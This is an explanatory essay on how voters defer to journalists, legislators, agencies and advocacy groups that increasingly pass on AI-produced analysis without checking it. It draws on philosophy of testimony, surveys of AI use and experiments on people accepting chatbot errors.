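# Chains of Deference When Expert Intermediaries Rely on AI Analysis

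## What is a chain of deference?

A chain of deference is a series of people or systems, each of which accepts a claim because the one before it did. Much of what citizens believe about public policy reaches them this way. Few voters can work out whether a pension reform is affordable, so they rely on a newspaper, a union, an agency official or their party's expert. Each of these is an *intermediary*, a person or body whose judgement others follow on a question they cannot assess themselves. An intermediary's *endorsement* is a public statement that a claim is true or a policy is good, which others use as a reason to agree. Intermediaries have always relied on other people's work. They now also rely on AI models, which can produce a policy analysis in minutes, and some intermediaries cannot check that analysis or do not check it even though they could.

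Suppose a state asks its voters to approve a water bond, which would let it borrow money for reservoirs and pipes. One voter doesn't know whether the project is worth the cost of repaying the loan, so she follows a taxpayers' association, which endorses the bond as worth it. The association follows its policy analyst, who took the cost analysis from an AI model. Each person, body or system in a chain of deference is a *link*, so the links here are the voter, the association, the analyst and the model. The claim passes from the model to the voter. The chain, traced back from the voter, ends at whichever link did not take the claim from anyone else.

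An *evaluator* is a link that judges the claim on its evidence instead of accepting it on someone's word. An analyst who reads the engineers' estimates and works through the repayment schedule is an evaluator. If she instead copies the model's figures into a memo, neither she nor anyone after her in this chain is an evaluator.

### Why following an endorsement can work

Deference of this kind can serve a voter well. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed California voters about five complicated, competing car insurance measures on the 1988 ballot. Voters who knew little about the content of the measures, but knew who had endorsed which, voted much as well-informed voters did. An endorsement could also count against a measure, as when insurers supported it and a driver wanted cheaper cover. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies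 and outcomes*, had already examined voting without such signals and showed that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can bring about the outcome they like least.

An endorsement helps a voter only under certain conditions, which Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins later worked out formally. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom*, restate them in terms of what the voter believes. She must believe that the endorser knows something she wants to know about the subject, and that they both prefer the same outcome. If she doubts that they share an interest, a penalty for misleading her can take its place, as perjury law does for a witness, and so can a visible step that requires a sacrifice from the endorser.

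These are conditions for persuasion. Whether the voter also chooses well depends on whether her beliefs about the endorser are true. The taxpayers' association may still want exactly what its members want, as it did twenty years ago, when its staff did the sums themselves. But if the staff now take the sums from a model they cannot assess, the voter's belief about the association's knowledge is out of date, and she has no way to notice. A penalty for lying does not help her much, because an analyst who passes on a wrong figure in good faith has not lied. The sanction that would apply to the analyst is *liability*, which means bearing a penalty or loss when a claim proves wrong, whether or not one can explain it.

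Endorsements probably influence fewer voters than readers of Lupia's study tend to assume. Burnett and McCubbins ran fifteen tests across three ballot measures in 2012 and found a significant effect in seven, though an effective endorsement could change the probability of a vote by as much as 50 percent. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins analysed an exit poll of about a thousand San Diego voters. Voters who knew that the electricity companies opposed a renewable energy measure were no more likely to vote in line with their own stated preferences than voters who knew neither that nor the basic facts. The worth of an endorsement therefore depends on the voters who actually use it, and their number varies from measure to measure.

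### Experts who depend on other experts

The association's knowledge is itself second-hand, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is normal for experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a person, B, can rationally believe a claim, p, without any evidence of her own if she has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons show that A has carried out the inquiry that p requires. They can be good reasons even if B could never have done that inquiry and would not understand its results. Hardwig also argued that someone who insists on thinking for herself about everything will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who defers. Asking other experts about A does not make B independent, since she then relies on them.

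Hardwig held that B's discovery that A has evidence for p does not add to the evidence for p, so a sound chain of such appeals "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees with Hardwig that experts depend on one another but holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert can be evidence for what the expert claims. This objection has some force, since a voter who learns that a careful analyst supports the bond seems to have learned something relevant to the bond. But Hardwig's condition can hold even if Almassi is right. Hardwig observed that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's, and if A has no reasons, B's confidence rests on a mistake about A.

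Hardwig's main example of dependence among experts is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. A physicist on the team told him that improving the accelerator and building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues got a given number in the article. Hardwig argues that an expert is an expert partly because she so often takes the layman's role within her own field.

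Hardwig reduced such cases to a scheme with five people. A has established one fact and B another. C takes A's fact on trust and knows what follows from it. D takes B's fact and C's conclusion on trust and knows that together they imply p. E takes D's word for p. If this is the only route to p, no single person holds all the evidence for it. He left readers to choose between two descriptions of the result. Either D and E know p "vicariously", without the evidence, or the five know p only as a community.

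On either description, A, B, C and D each contribute a piece that they know for themselves, and only E adds nothing. A long chain is no worse than a short one if the evidence is spread among people in it who have each examined their part. In the water bond chain, the association and the analyst are both in E's position, and an AI model replaces the people who did the work in Hardwig's example. Philosophers dispute whether a model can fill that role and so end a chain properly. Part of the difficulty is *epistemic opacity*, which means that a user cannot know or survey all the steps that led a system to its output. Hardwig's physicists could not survey all the steps either, but they could ask a colleague about each one.

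### What a novice can go by

If B's reasons have to be reasons about A, it matters what B can find out. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had made the layperson's trust look blinder than it needs to be. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts
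- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Some of these are much weaker evidence if the expert has not evaluated the claim herself. Arguments are the clearest example. A novice usually cannot test an expert's premises, but she can watch a debate and see that one side rebuts every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counted this as a fallible indicator that the better performer knows more. The inference assumes that the person giving the answers worked them out. Goldman already distrusted quick, smooth replies because coached witnesses can produce them. An analyst who gets her rebuttals from a model can produce them too.

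Agreement among experts depends on evaluation in a way that Goldman made exact. He used the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable an endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 gives the hearer no reason to change her mind. (Goldman wrote about experts' beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same for their endorsements.) For two endorsers, X and Y, the ratio for their joint endorsement is a product:

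[P(X endorses, if true) ÷ P(X endorses, if false)] × [P(Y endorses, if X does and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y endorses, if X does and the claim is false)]

If Y follows X just as often when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing to X's. This holds whether Y follows X always or only 40 percent of the time. Goldman called such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" and gave the examples of a guru's disciples and people who repeat a rumour. A board that adopts its analyst's memos without being able to spot a bad one is also a non-discriminating reflector. So are three associations whose analysts asked the same model the same question and repeated its answer, although a voter would see three separate bodies in agreement.

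Y adds weight only if she is more likely to reject the claim when it is false than when it is true. Goldman described two ways this can happen. Y can reach the conclusion separately, for example through her own experiment, or she can start from X's reasons and look for flaws that X missed. Both routes supply an *independent check*, which is a test that could reject the claim and does not depend on the source being tested. Asking the model whether its cost analysis is correct would not normally qualify.

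Credentials show that established experts once found this person competent in the field's methods, but the voter has to assume that the person used those methods on this bond.

Evidence about interests does not depend on that assumption. Goldman cited a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use that fact without knowing how anyone did the analysis. But finding no conflict of interest only removes a reason for distrust, since a disinterested analyst may still know nothing about reservoirs.

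Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, and they are also the most interesting case for AI. An ordinary person cannot predict an eclipse, but on the day she can see whether the astronomer was right. After enough correct predictions, she can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even if she has no idea what it is. By the same reasoning, a model with a long record of cost estimates that later proved accurate would earn trust as the astronomer does, even if its workings were opaque. But today's claim must come from the same process that built the record. If the association's good name rests on two decades of analysts doing their own calculations, it reflects a method that the association has since dropped. A record on this kind of question also grows very slowly, because the full cost of a water bond may take decades to become clear.

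### Three uses of AI by an intermediary

An AI model is a link in a chain of deference if somebody accepted a claim because the model produced it. This definition leaves open what kind of thing the model is. Most philosophical accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present systems have no such intentions. Bell proposes reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers wherever that helps to answer a question about when to rely on them. Calling a model a link requires even less than this, but whether a model was a link in a given case depends on how the intermediary used it.

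The analyst may use the model as a tool and check the result. For example, she has it draft a repayment schedule, then recalculates the total from the loan's interest rate and term and compares the construction costs with those of similar projects. She is still an evaluator, and her endorsement rests on her own judgement, much as it would if she had used a spreadsheet. This holds only if the check could have led her to reject the result. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can reduce her review to a quick read-through.

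She may instead cite the model as a source, so that the association's leaflet gives the cost figure and names the AI model that produced it. The voter can now see one more link and can ask about the model's record or the interests of the company that built it. But the citation is still of limited use to the voter. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, describes a human precedent. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy, and *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and dozens of other outlets reported the number. McKinsey based it on a "proprietary database" and more than a hundred experts whom the firm did not name. Readers could learn whose figure it was, but neither they nor the journalists could examine the reasoning. Boyd worries that novices, who identify experts partly by their willingness to give reasons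 and answer criticism, lose that test when an expert keeps the method closed.

Alternatively, the analyst may not disclose that the model wrote what she endorses. She puts its cost analysis into a memo under her own name, the association publishes the memo's conclusion under its letterhead, and the voter sees no sign of a model. If nobody has checked the analysis, this is *pass-through*, which means repeating an analysis as one's own endorsement without an independent check. The definition depends on the missing check more than the missing credit, because an analyst who verified every figure but never mentioned the model has not misled anyone about whether she checked the analysis.

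Pass-through also weakens *answerability*, the duty and ability to give reasons for a claim when asked. If a reporter calls the association to ask why it expects construction costs to stay within the estimate, the analyst who answers has a duty to explain but may not be able to. She can ask the model for reasons, but she would be passing those on too. Liability is separate, because the association could pay for a wrong endorsement even if no one there could say what went wrong.

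Goldman has an example that fits the voter's position. A man sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut hears someone nearby describing the traffic, and he has some reason to believe the descriptions. He loses that reason when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. If he then learns that a friend with a clear view of the road is telling the speaker what to say through an earpiece, he has a reason again, but it now rests on the friend's eyesight. Defenders of relying on AI can argue the same way about the water bond. If the model estimates costs better than the analyst would have, using it has improved the endorsement, even though the voter's reasons for trusting the endorsement concern a different link in the chain. The endorsement's value to her then depends on how often the model is right and whether anyone in the chain would have stopped its errors.

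## How much do intermediaries already rely on AI?

In recent surveys, most journalists and most US federal policymakers report using AI at work, but much of that use is clerical. A reporter who has a model transcribe an interview still decides for herself what the interview means. Her endorsement relies on AI only if a model did some of the work behind her judgement, such as finding the evidence, assessing a source or drafting the argument. Headline figures for "AI use" usually combine clerical use with this kind of reliance.

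### Journalists

The most detailed survey is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, published in November 2025. Between August and November 2024, researchers asked a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists how often they used AI for each of 31 tasks. About 56 percent used AI for at least one task every week, and only 16 percent had never used it.

More than half of the UK journalists used AI weekly, and clerical tasks were the most common use. At least once a month, 49 percent used it for transcription or captions, 33 percent for translation and 30 percent for grammar checks or copy-editing. Only 22 percent used it monthly for story research, which a story's claims rest on, and 4 percent did so daily. Twelve percent used it monthly for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources, and 10 percent for writing first drafts.

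The 12 percent figure for fact-checking is hard to interpret. A journalist who uses a model to test a minister's claim adds a check on the minister, but she relies on the model's answer unless she looks at the evidence herself.

The use of AI for research may also be less visible inside newsrooms than other uses. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists used AI themselves, but only eighth among those for which they knew their main outlet used it. The Reuters Institute's researchers suggest that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling colleagues that they use AI. Journalists with the most managerial authority were three times as likely to use AI daily as those with limited editorial responsibility, so an editor who might catch a reporter's unchecked AI research may well be using the same tools.

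A newer survey suggests that journalists use AI more for research. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports results from nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets. Cision, a public relations company, ran the survey and has a commercial interest in how journalists work with the people who pitch to them. Only 21 percent of the journalists said they used no AI tools, down from 33 percent a year earlier. Some 43 percent used AI for research and fact-checking, about as many as used it to transcribe or summarise interviews. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because Cision put research and fact-checking in one category and the UK researchers counted even simple rule-based automation as AI. Abramo finds it reassuring that journalists mostly use AI for work "around the story", but research and fact-checking are how journalists decide whether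 a claim is true.

Intermediaries seem to use AI less for numerical analysis than for other tasks. Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany, who mainly used AI for help with text and rarely for processing data. The paper cites earlier research finding that journalists often receive statistics already analysed, in press releases or academic studies, and seldom evaluate them independently. A local reporter's reliance on AI analysis may therefore depend more on the people who supply her numbers than on her own use of AI.

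*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use from published text instead of asking journalists about it. The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a text came from an AI model. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing, so the paper estimates that about 9 percent were at least partly written by AI.

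Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so the detector's accuracy needs outside support. In one test, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles (0.1 percent) from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had access to a capable chatbot. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false alarms. GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same result as Pangram for 98 percent of a sample that Pangram had labeled human and 78 percent of a sample it had labeled AI-generated. False alarms therefore cannot explain most of the 9 percent, although the boundary between mixed and human writing is less certain.

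Rates also varied widely between newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. Weather reports had the highest scores, but few voters look to them for political guidance. The rate for health stories was 11.7 percent.

Opinion pages at the large papers are more relevant to a voter looking for someone to follow. In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles in the same papers. It almost never flagged regular columnists. Most of the flagged pieces came from occasional contributors, and the rates were highest among politicians, executives and scientists. Readers give weight to these people's names, and an opinion piece is often an endorsement.

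But a detector responds to wording, and an endorsement can rely on AI without containing any AI prose. The detector may flag an article by a senator who worked out her own position and had a model polish the sentences, but it will probably miss one by a columnist who took her whole argument from a model and rewrote it by hand. Most of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, and Russell and colleagues say they cannot tell what part the AI played in those. The 9 percent could therefore be higher or lower than the share of articles whose analysis came from a model.

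The audit gives some direct evidence about checking. The researchers read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination (a fluent but false or unsupported claim) in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical examples were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events, which a check against the source could have caught. Differences between newspapers may explain part of the gap, since small local papers use AI more and may have fewer editors. Even so, in those 41 articles, either nobody checked the hallucinated claim or the check failed.

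Readers were seldom told about the use of AI. In a separate sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed it. Sometimes the reporter may not have known about it either. Pangram classed one article in the *Calexico Chronicle* as human-written but classed a quotation in it, about a school grant, as AI-generated. The researchers think someone probably gave the reporter the quotation in that form, which would mean that AI entered the chain one link before the journalist.

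### Legislators and their staff

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with garbled text, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". An aide had pasted in the answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without removing the label. Luna was unconcerned and said that most staff use such tools. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August 2026 *Washington Post* investigation published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, opens with this incident and draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers.

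The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half are now in use. That number is a poor measure of reliance, because staff also use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and because their tasks vary. One press secretary asked Claude for a list of the reporters in a town and then phoned them herself. A Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. A model that suggests witnesses can influence which experts a committee hears, and so the committee's view, even if staff write the whole report.

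Members of Congress consult chatbots too. Representative Mike Flood asked one where private equity firms were buying up family homes while he worked on a housing bill that later passed. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives, and compares it to talking to an expert who may not be completely right. A citizen who follows Tuberville on Medicare may be relying partly on a ChatGPT answer that neither of them has checked. It is unclear from the interview whether he or his staff verify what ChatGPT tells him before he uses it.

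Survey figures suggest that policymakers' use of AI is growing. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Penta Group, a consultancy, conducted the survey and shared the results with Axios. In the survey, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research on policies and issues (42 percent) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40 percent).

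The 27 percent figure comes closest to measuring AI's influence on what policymakers endorse, because it concerns their views rather than their use of AI to draft text. But it is self-reported. Someone who spends ten minutes with a chatbot before a meeting may not think that it "informed" her perspective, while someone else may say it did because it confirmed what she already thought.

Penta also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily, by 69 percent to 57. But Democratic members' offices paid AI companies more than Republican offices did, $54,165 against $15,782 in the year to March 2026, according to a CNBC analysis of House spending reported by Quartz. These findings can both be true, because CNBC could not count free accounts or AI features bundled into larger contracts, such as Copilot, and Penta's respondents included people outside Congress. CNBC could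 trace only $113,740 in payments across the whole House, which shows how much AI use has no separate line in the accounts.

Representative Julie Fedorchak's office has AI write briefing memos from a database of legislation and constituents' material. Some of these tools let many offices use the output of one person's prompt. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* describes a website that Zachary Florman, a Democratic aide, built in his spare time with Google's Gemini. It summarises bills and lists arguments for and against them, and friends in other offices asked to use it. Florman included page numbers so that users could check its work. If they don't, several offices may seem to agree about a bill only because they read the same summary.

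The nonpartisan offices that support Congress have adopted AI more slowly. The Congressional Research Service, which writes policy analysis for members, has tested AI on bill summaries for years and still has a backlog of thousands, according to Wilson's *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

AI text is common in what Congress publishes, but mostly in material of little consequence. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record and the text of proposed bills through Pangram, an AI-text detector. AI had largely written about 3 percent of floor speeches and 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", the congratulations, commendations and other material that members submit without reading aloud. Decker found no sign that AI had changed the policies in substantive bills. The analysis is a preliminary blog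 post that relied on Claude to score the ideology of the texts, and Decker has already withdrawn one result after finding an error. Still, it is a reason not to treat AI prose as proof that AI shaped a decision.

#### Draft laws

Much of a bill's policy is decided during drafting, even when a politician appears to have settled it beforehand. Staff in the House send their proposals to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn them into legal language. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cited a person who had advised the office as saying that its lawyers spend longer fixing such drafts than they would spend writing the bills themselves.

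Some of the errors would change who benefits from a law. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026) gives the example of a draft that defines "state" as the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI also misses the difference between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. These differences affect who gets money and how much, so a staffer who doesn't notice such an error can't tell her boss what the bill does. According to Engadget, drafting with AI means staff are no longer forced to "learn the issue as deeply".

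The office's lawyers provide a check in this chain because they read the draft and can reject its wording, but they do not judge whether the policy is good. Their capacity is limited. The office had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, and 58 percent of its attorneys had served for less than ten years. In the previous Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced.

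Politico's reporter spoke to eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office, some of them anonymously, and nobody has published a count of AI-written drafts. Several outlets retold the story, but they all rely on the same interviews, so their agreement adds little. The strain also has causes other than AI. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of tax law for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices before he wrote any text. That practice had weakened long before chatbots, as committees began to demand legal language earlier and outside groups wrote more of it. The post suggests AI could even restore some of Hussey's questioning, if staff used it to test proposals as well as produce them.

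#### State legislatures

State legislators often have few staff or none, which gives them a stronger reason to use AI. Surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 20 percent of legislative staff used generative AI in 2024 and 44 percent in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use 'safety goggles' when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025). The 2024 figure came from only 79 responses, and the 2025 sample was probably no larger. Route Fifty reported that 16 respondents in 2025 had an office AI policy, and McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* gave their share as 23.5 percent, which implies about 68 responses. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

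AI can influence a policy without writing the final version. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Monique Priestley, a Democratic legislator in Vermont, used language models to examine how other states protect the data they hold, and found a California law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on the issue, and introduced a bill based on California's. The models influenced which option she considered, but she took that option to people who could have told her it was a bad one. In South Dakota, State Senator Amber Hulse told the *Post* that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation.

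### Government agencies

A US agency that wants to change a regulation usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons. Officials can use AI at each step. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies' reports list tools under development that sort public comments, and the Treasury reported one that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents. Even sorting comments is only partly clerical, because if a model files a serious objection under the wrong heading, the official who should answer it may never read it.

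The most ambitious documented plan is the Department of Transportation's. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to draft rules with Google's Gemini and go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. According to Ascher (2026), officials apparently believed that AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the work that legal and policy experts usually do, and the department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. Staff who attended a demonstration said the presenter called most of the text in the preambles to the department's rules "word salad" that Gemini could produce. But agencies use the preamble to explain why they chose a rule. An official who has Gemini write that explanation after the rule is chosen may have good reasons of her own, but she may also be passing on reasons she has never examined.

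Such plans do not always materialise. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and promised to save 93 percent of the working hours. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, later noted that the large number of repeals expected had not appeared and that nobody knew what had become of the proposal.

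The legal scholar Bridget Dooling states that agencies are already using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). This makes it difficult to find out how many rules AI has helped to write, and a citizen who relies on an agency's judgement about a safety rule cannot tell whether the analysis behind it came from staff or from a model.

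Outside federal rulemaking, the evidence is broader and less specific. In July 2025, Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to scan regulations, aiming to cut them by a third. Smart Cities Dive reports that US states use generative AI to draft, review and summarise policy documents and legislation. According to an index announced by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, more than 70 percent of public servants worldwide use AI. Voters don't follow the judgement of many of these public servants, so the figure is weak evidence about AI use in endorsements.

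### Advocacy groups, think tanks and parties

The evidence is thin. It consists mostly of single cases and remarks by people who receive these organisations' material, so it is impossible to say what share of advocacy groups resemble the taxpayers' association in the water bond example.

Gizmodo, drawing on the Politico report, cites a congressional staffer who said that people and organisations outside Congress are a big part of the problem with AI-drafted bills. Marci Harris, who runs the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, told CNBC that lobbyists and constituents now use AI to send longer and more detailed documents. More detail can make a group look better informed than it is, and length is now even weaker evidence of effort than it was when someone had to write the pages.

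In Vermont, legislative staff told Priestley they worry that lobbyists could hand AI-written amendments straight to a committee, and that the text could become law without a lawyer reviewing it. Priestley did not know of a case where this had happened. McQue also reported that DOGESC, a South Carolina political action committee that wants to cut state regulation, used Vulcan's tools. Vulcan's chief executive has since denied working with the group, so this is not an established case.

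The clearest example among political parties comes from Iowa, where Republican and Democratic caucus staff in the state's House both used an AI platform called Legible in the 2025 session to analyse bills and track more than 2,000 of them. McNally reports that staff could ask questions about a bill through a chat feature. Caucus staff serve as party experts because members who have no time to read a bill depend on them to explain it. The two caucuses may still have reached opposite conclusions about the same bills, but if the platform misread a clause, neither party's analysis would necessarily have alerted the other to the mistake.

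### How often do intermediaries check?

Almost all of these figures measure use. Penta's 42 percent who use AI for background research could include both aides who check the model's answers and aides who pass them on unchecked, and the survey results do not separate the two. The same is true of the figures for UK journalists who use AI for story research and the NCSL percentages for state employees.

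Self-reports also miss people who won't admit to using AI, which is why Will Clark of the NCSL thinks his survey understates its use. People are probably even less willing to admit that they did not check the AI's output. Priestley, who has a colleague look over her own work, said she didn't know how many other legislators were "just blindly asking ChatGPT for things". Idaho's legislative staff agency tells its researchers to leave ChatGPT before the final step and verify every figure by hand, but that doesn't show whether they follow the instruction when they are busy.

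One survey did cover checking, but among the general public. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll with Morning Consult in which more than a quarter of adults said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Professionals might check more often, because their reputation depends on accuracy, or less often, because they use AI more and work under deadlines.

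Intermediaries might also gradually check AI output less without noticing. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, reviewed about 200 works on AI in journalism and argued that newsrooms hand over editorial judgement through daily routines, without anyone adopting a policy to do so. This is an interpretation of the literature, not a measurement. If they are right, even honest answers to a survey would miss part of the change, because an editor who approves one AI summary after another may believe she is still evaluating them. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the model's output with the published text and see which errors the intermediary removed. Luna's aide left the model's label in the text, so anyone could see that nobody had read the first line closely. If the aide had deleted the label, the public record would not show whether anyone had checked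 the rest.

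## Can intermediaries tell when the AI is wrong?

People who consult an AI model often accept a wrong answer, even when they could have checked it in under a minute. Training seems to help somewhat. In some trials, AI errors rarely harm experts' work, but this can happen even when the experts miss most of the errors, if the AI makes few of them.

An intermediary's ability to catch an error depends on how much work it takes to expose. If the model's analysis of the water bond cites a study of reservoir costs that does not exist, the association's analyst can discover this with one search, just as West Midlands Police could have discovered that a football match in one of its intelligence reports never took place. Other errors take much more work to check. If the analysis rests on a simulation of the state's demand for water over thirty years, she needs the data, the code and perhaps a week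 to find out whether she gets the same result. With the leaflet due at the printer on Friday, she will probably accept the simulation without checking it.

Some errors are beyond an analyst's expertise, and more time would not help her find them. A simulation might treat a snow-fed river as if it were rain-fed, and an analyst trained in public finance could rerun it perfectly and get the same wrong number. Congressional staff are in a similar position when they send the House's lawyers an AI-written bill that confuses a tax credit with a deduction.

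Intermediaries also need to recognize when the AI is right. An analyst who rejected everything the model produced would never pass on its mistakes, but she would also discard its correct work. The most informative experiments therefore record how often people accept advice when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

### Puzzles that anyone could check

The best-known experiments of this kind used short reasoning puzzles. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. At that price, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Few errors are easier to check than a wrong answer to such a puzzle.

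Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people each attempted seven puzzles like this. Most participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

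In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones, so they were only about 1.16 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. With a likelihood ratio this close to 1, an onlooker who saw a person accept an answer would learn almost nothing about whether it was correct.

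Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted that answer 73.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the remaining 7.1 percent. A 30-second limit lowered the share who rejected the wrong answer and found the right one to 6.2 percent.

The acceptance figures overstate how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and many participants would have given them anyway, since people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of that effect. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, which makes it much less reliable than a current model would be on such puzzles.

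In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, still less than half, compared with 20.0 percent among participants who got neither pay nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2 percent against 87.6), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

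The same participants received both pay and feedback, so the experiment cannot show which one helped. This matters for intermediaries. A journalist has a reputation to protect, which works somewhat like pay, but she seldom learns within seconds whether a claim was true. An analyst who endorsed the water bond may not get feedback until after she has retired.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but their paper states that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes the goal as getting people to benefit from AI when it is correct without losing out when it is wrong.

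The effect on confidence may matter more for a chain of deference. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. A voter who cannot judge the bond may well rely on how confident the association sounds, and an analyst can sound more confident after consulting a model that gave her wrong answers.

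### People stop saying "I don't know"

An intermediary who cannot check a claim can decline to endorse it. For example, a taxpayers' association may take no position on a ballot measure, and a reporter may leave out a number. Access to AI seems to make people much less willing to do this.

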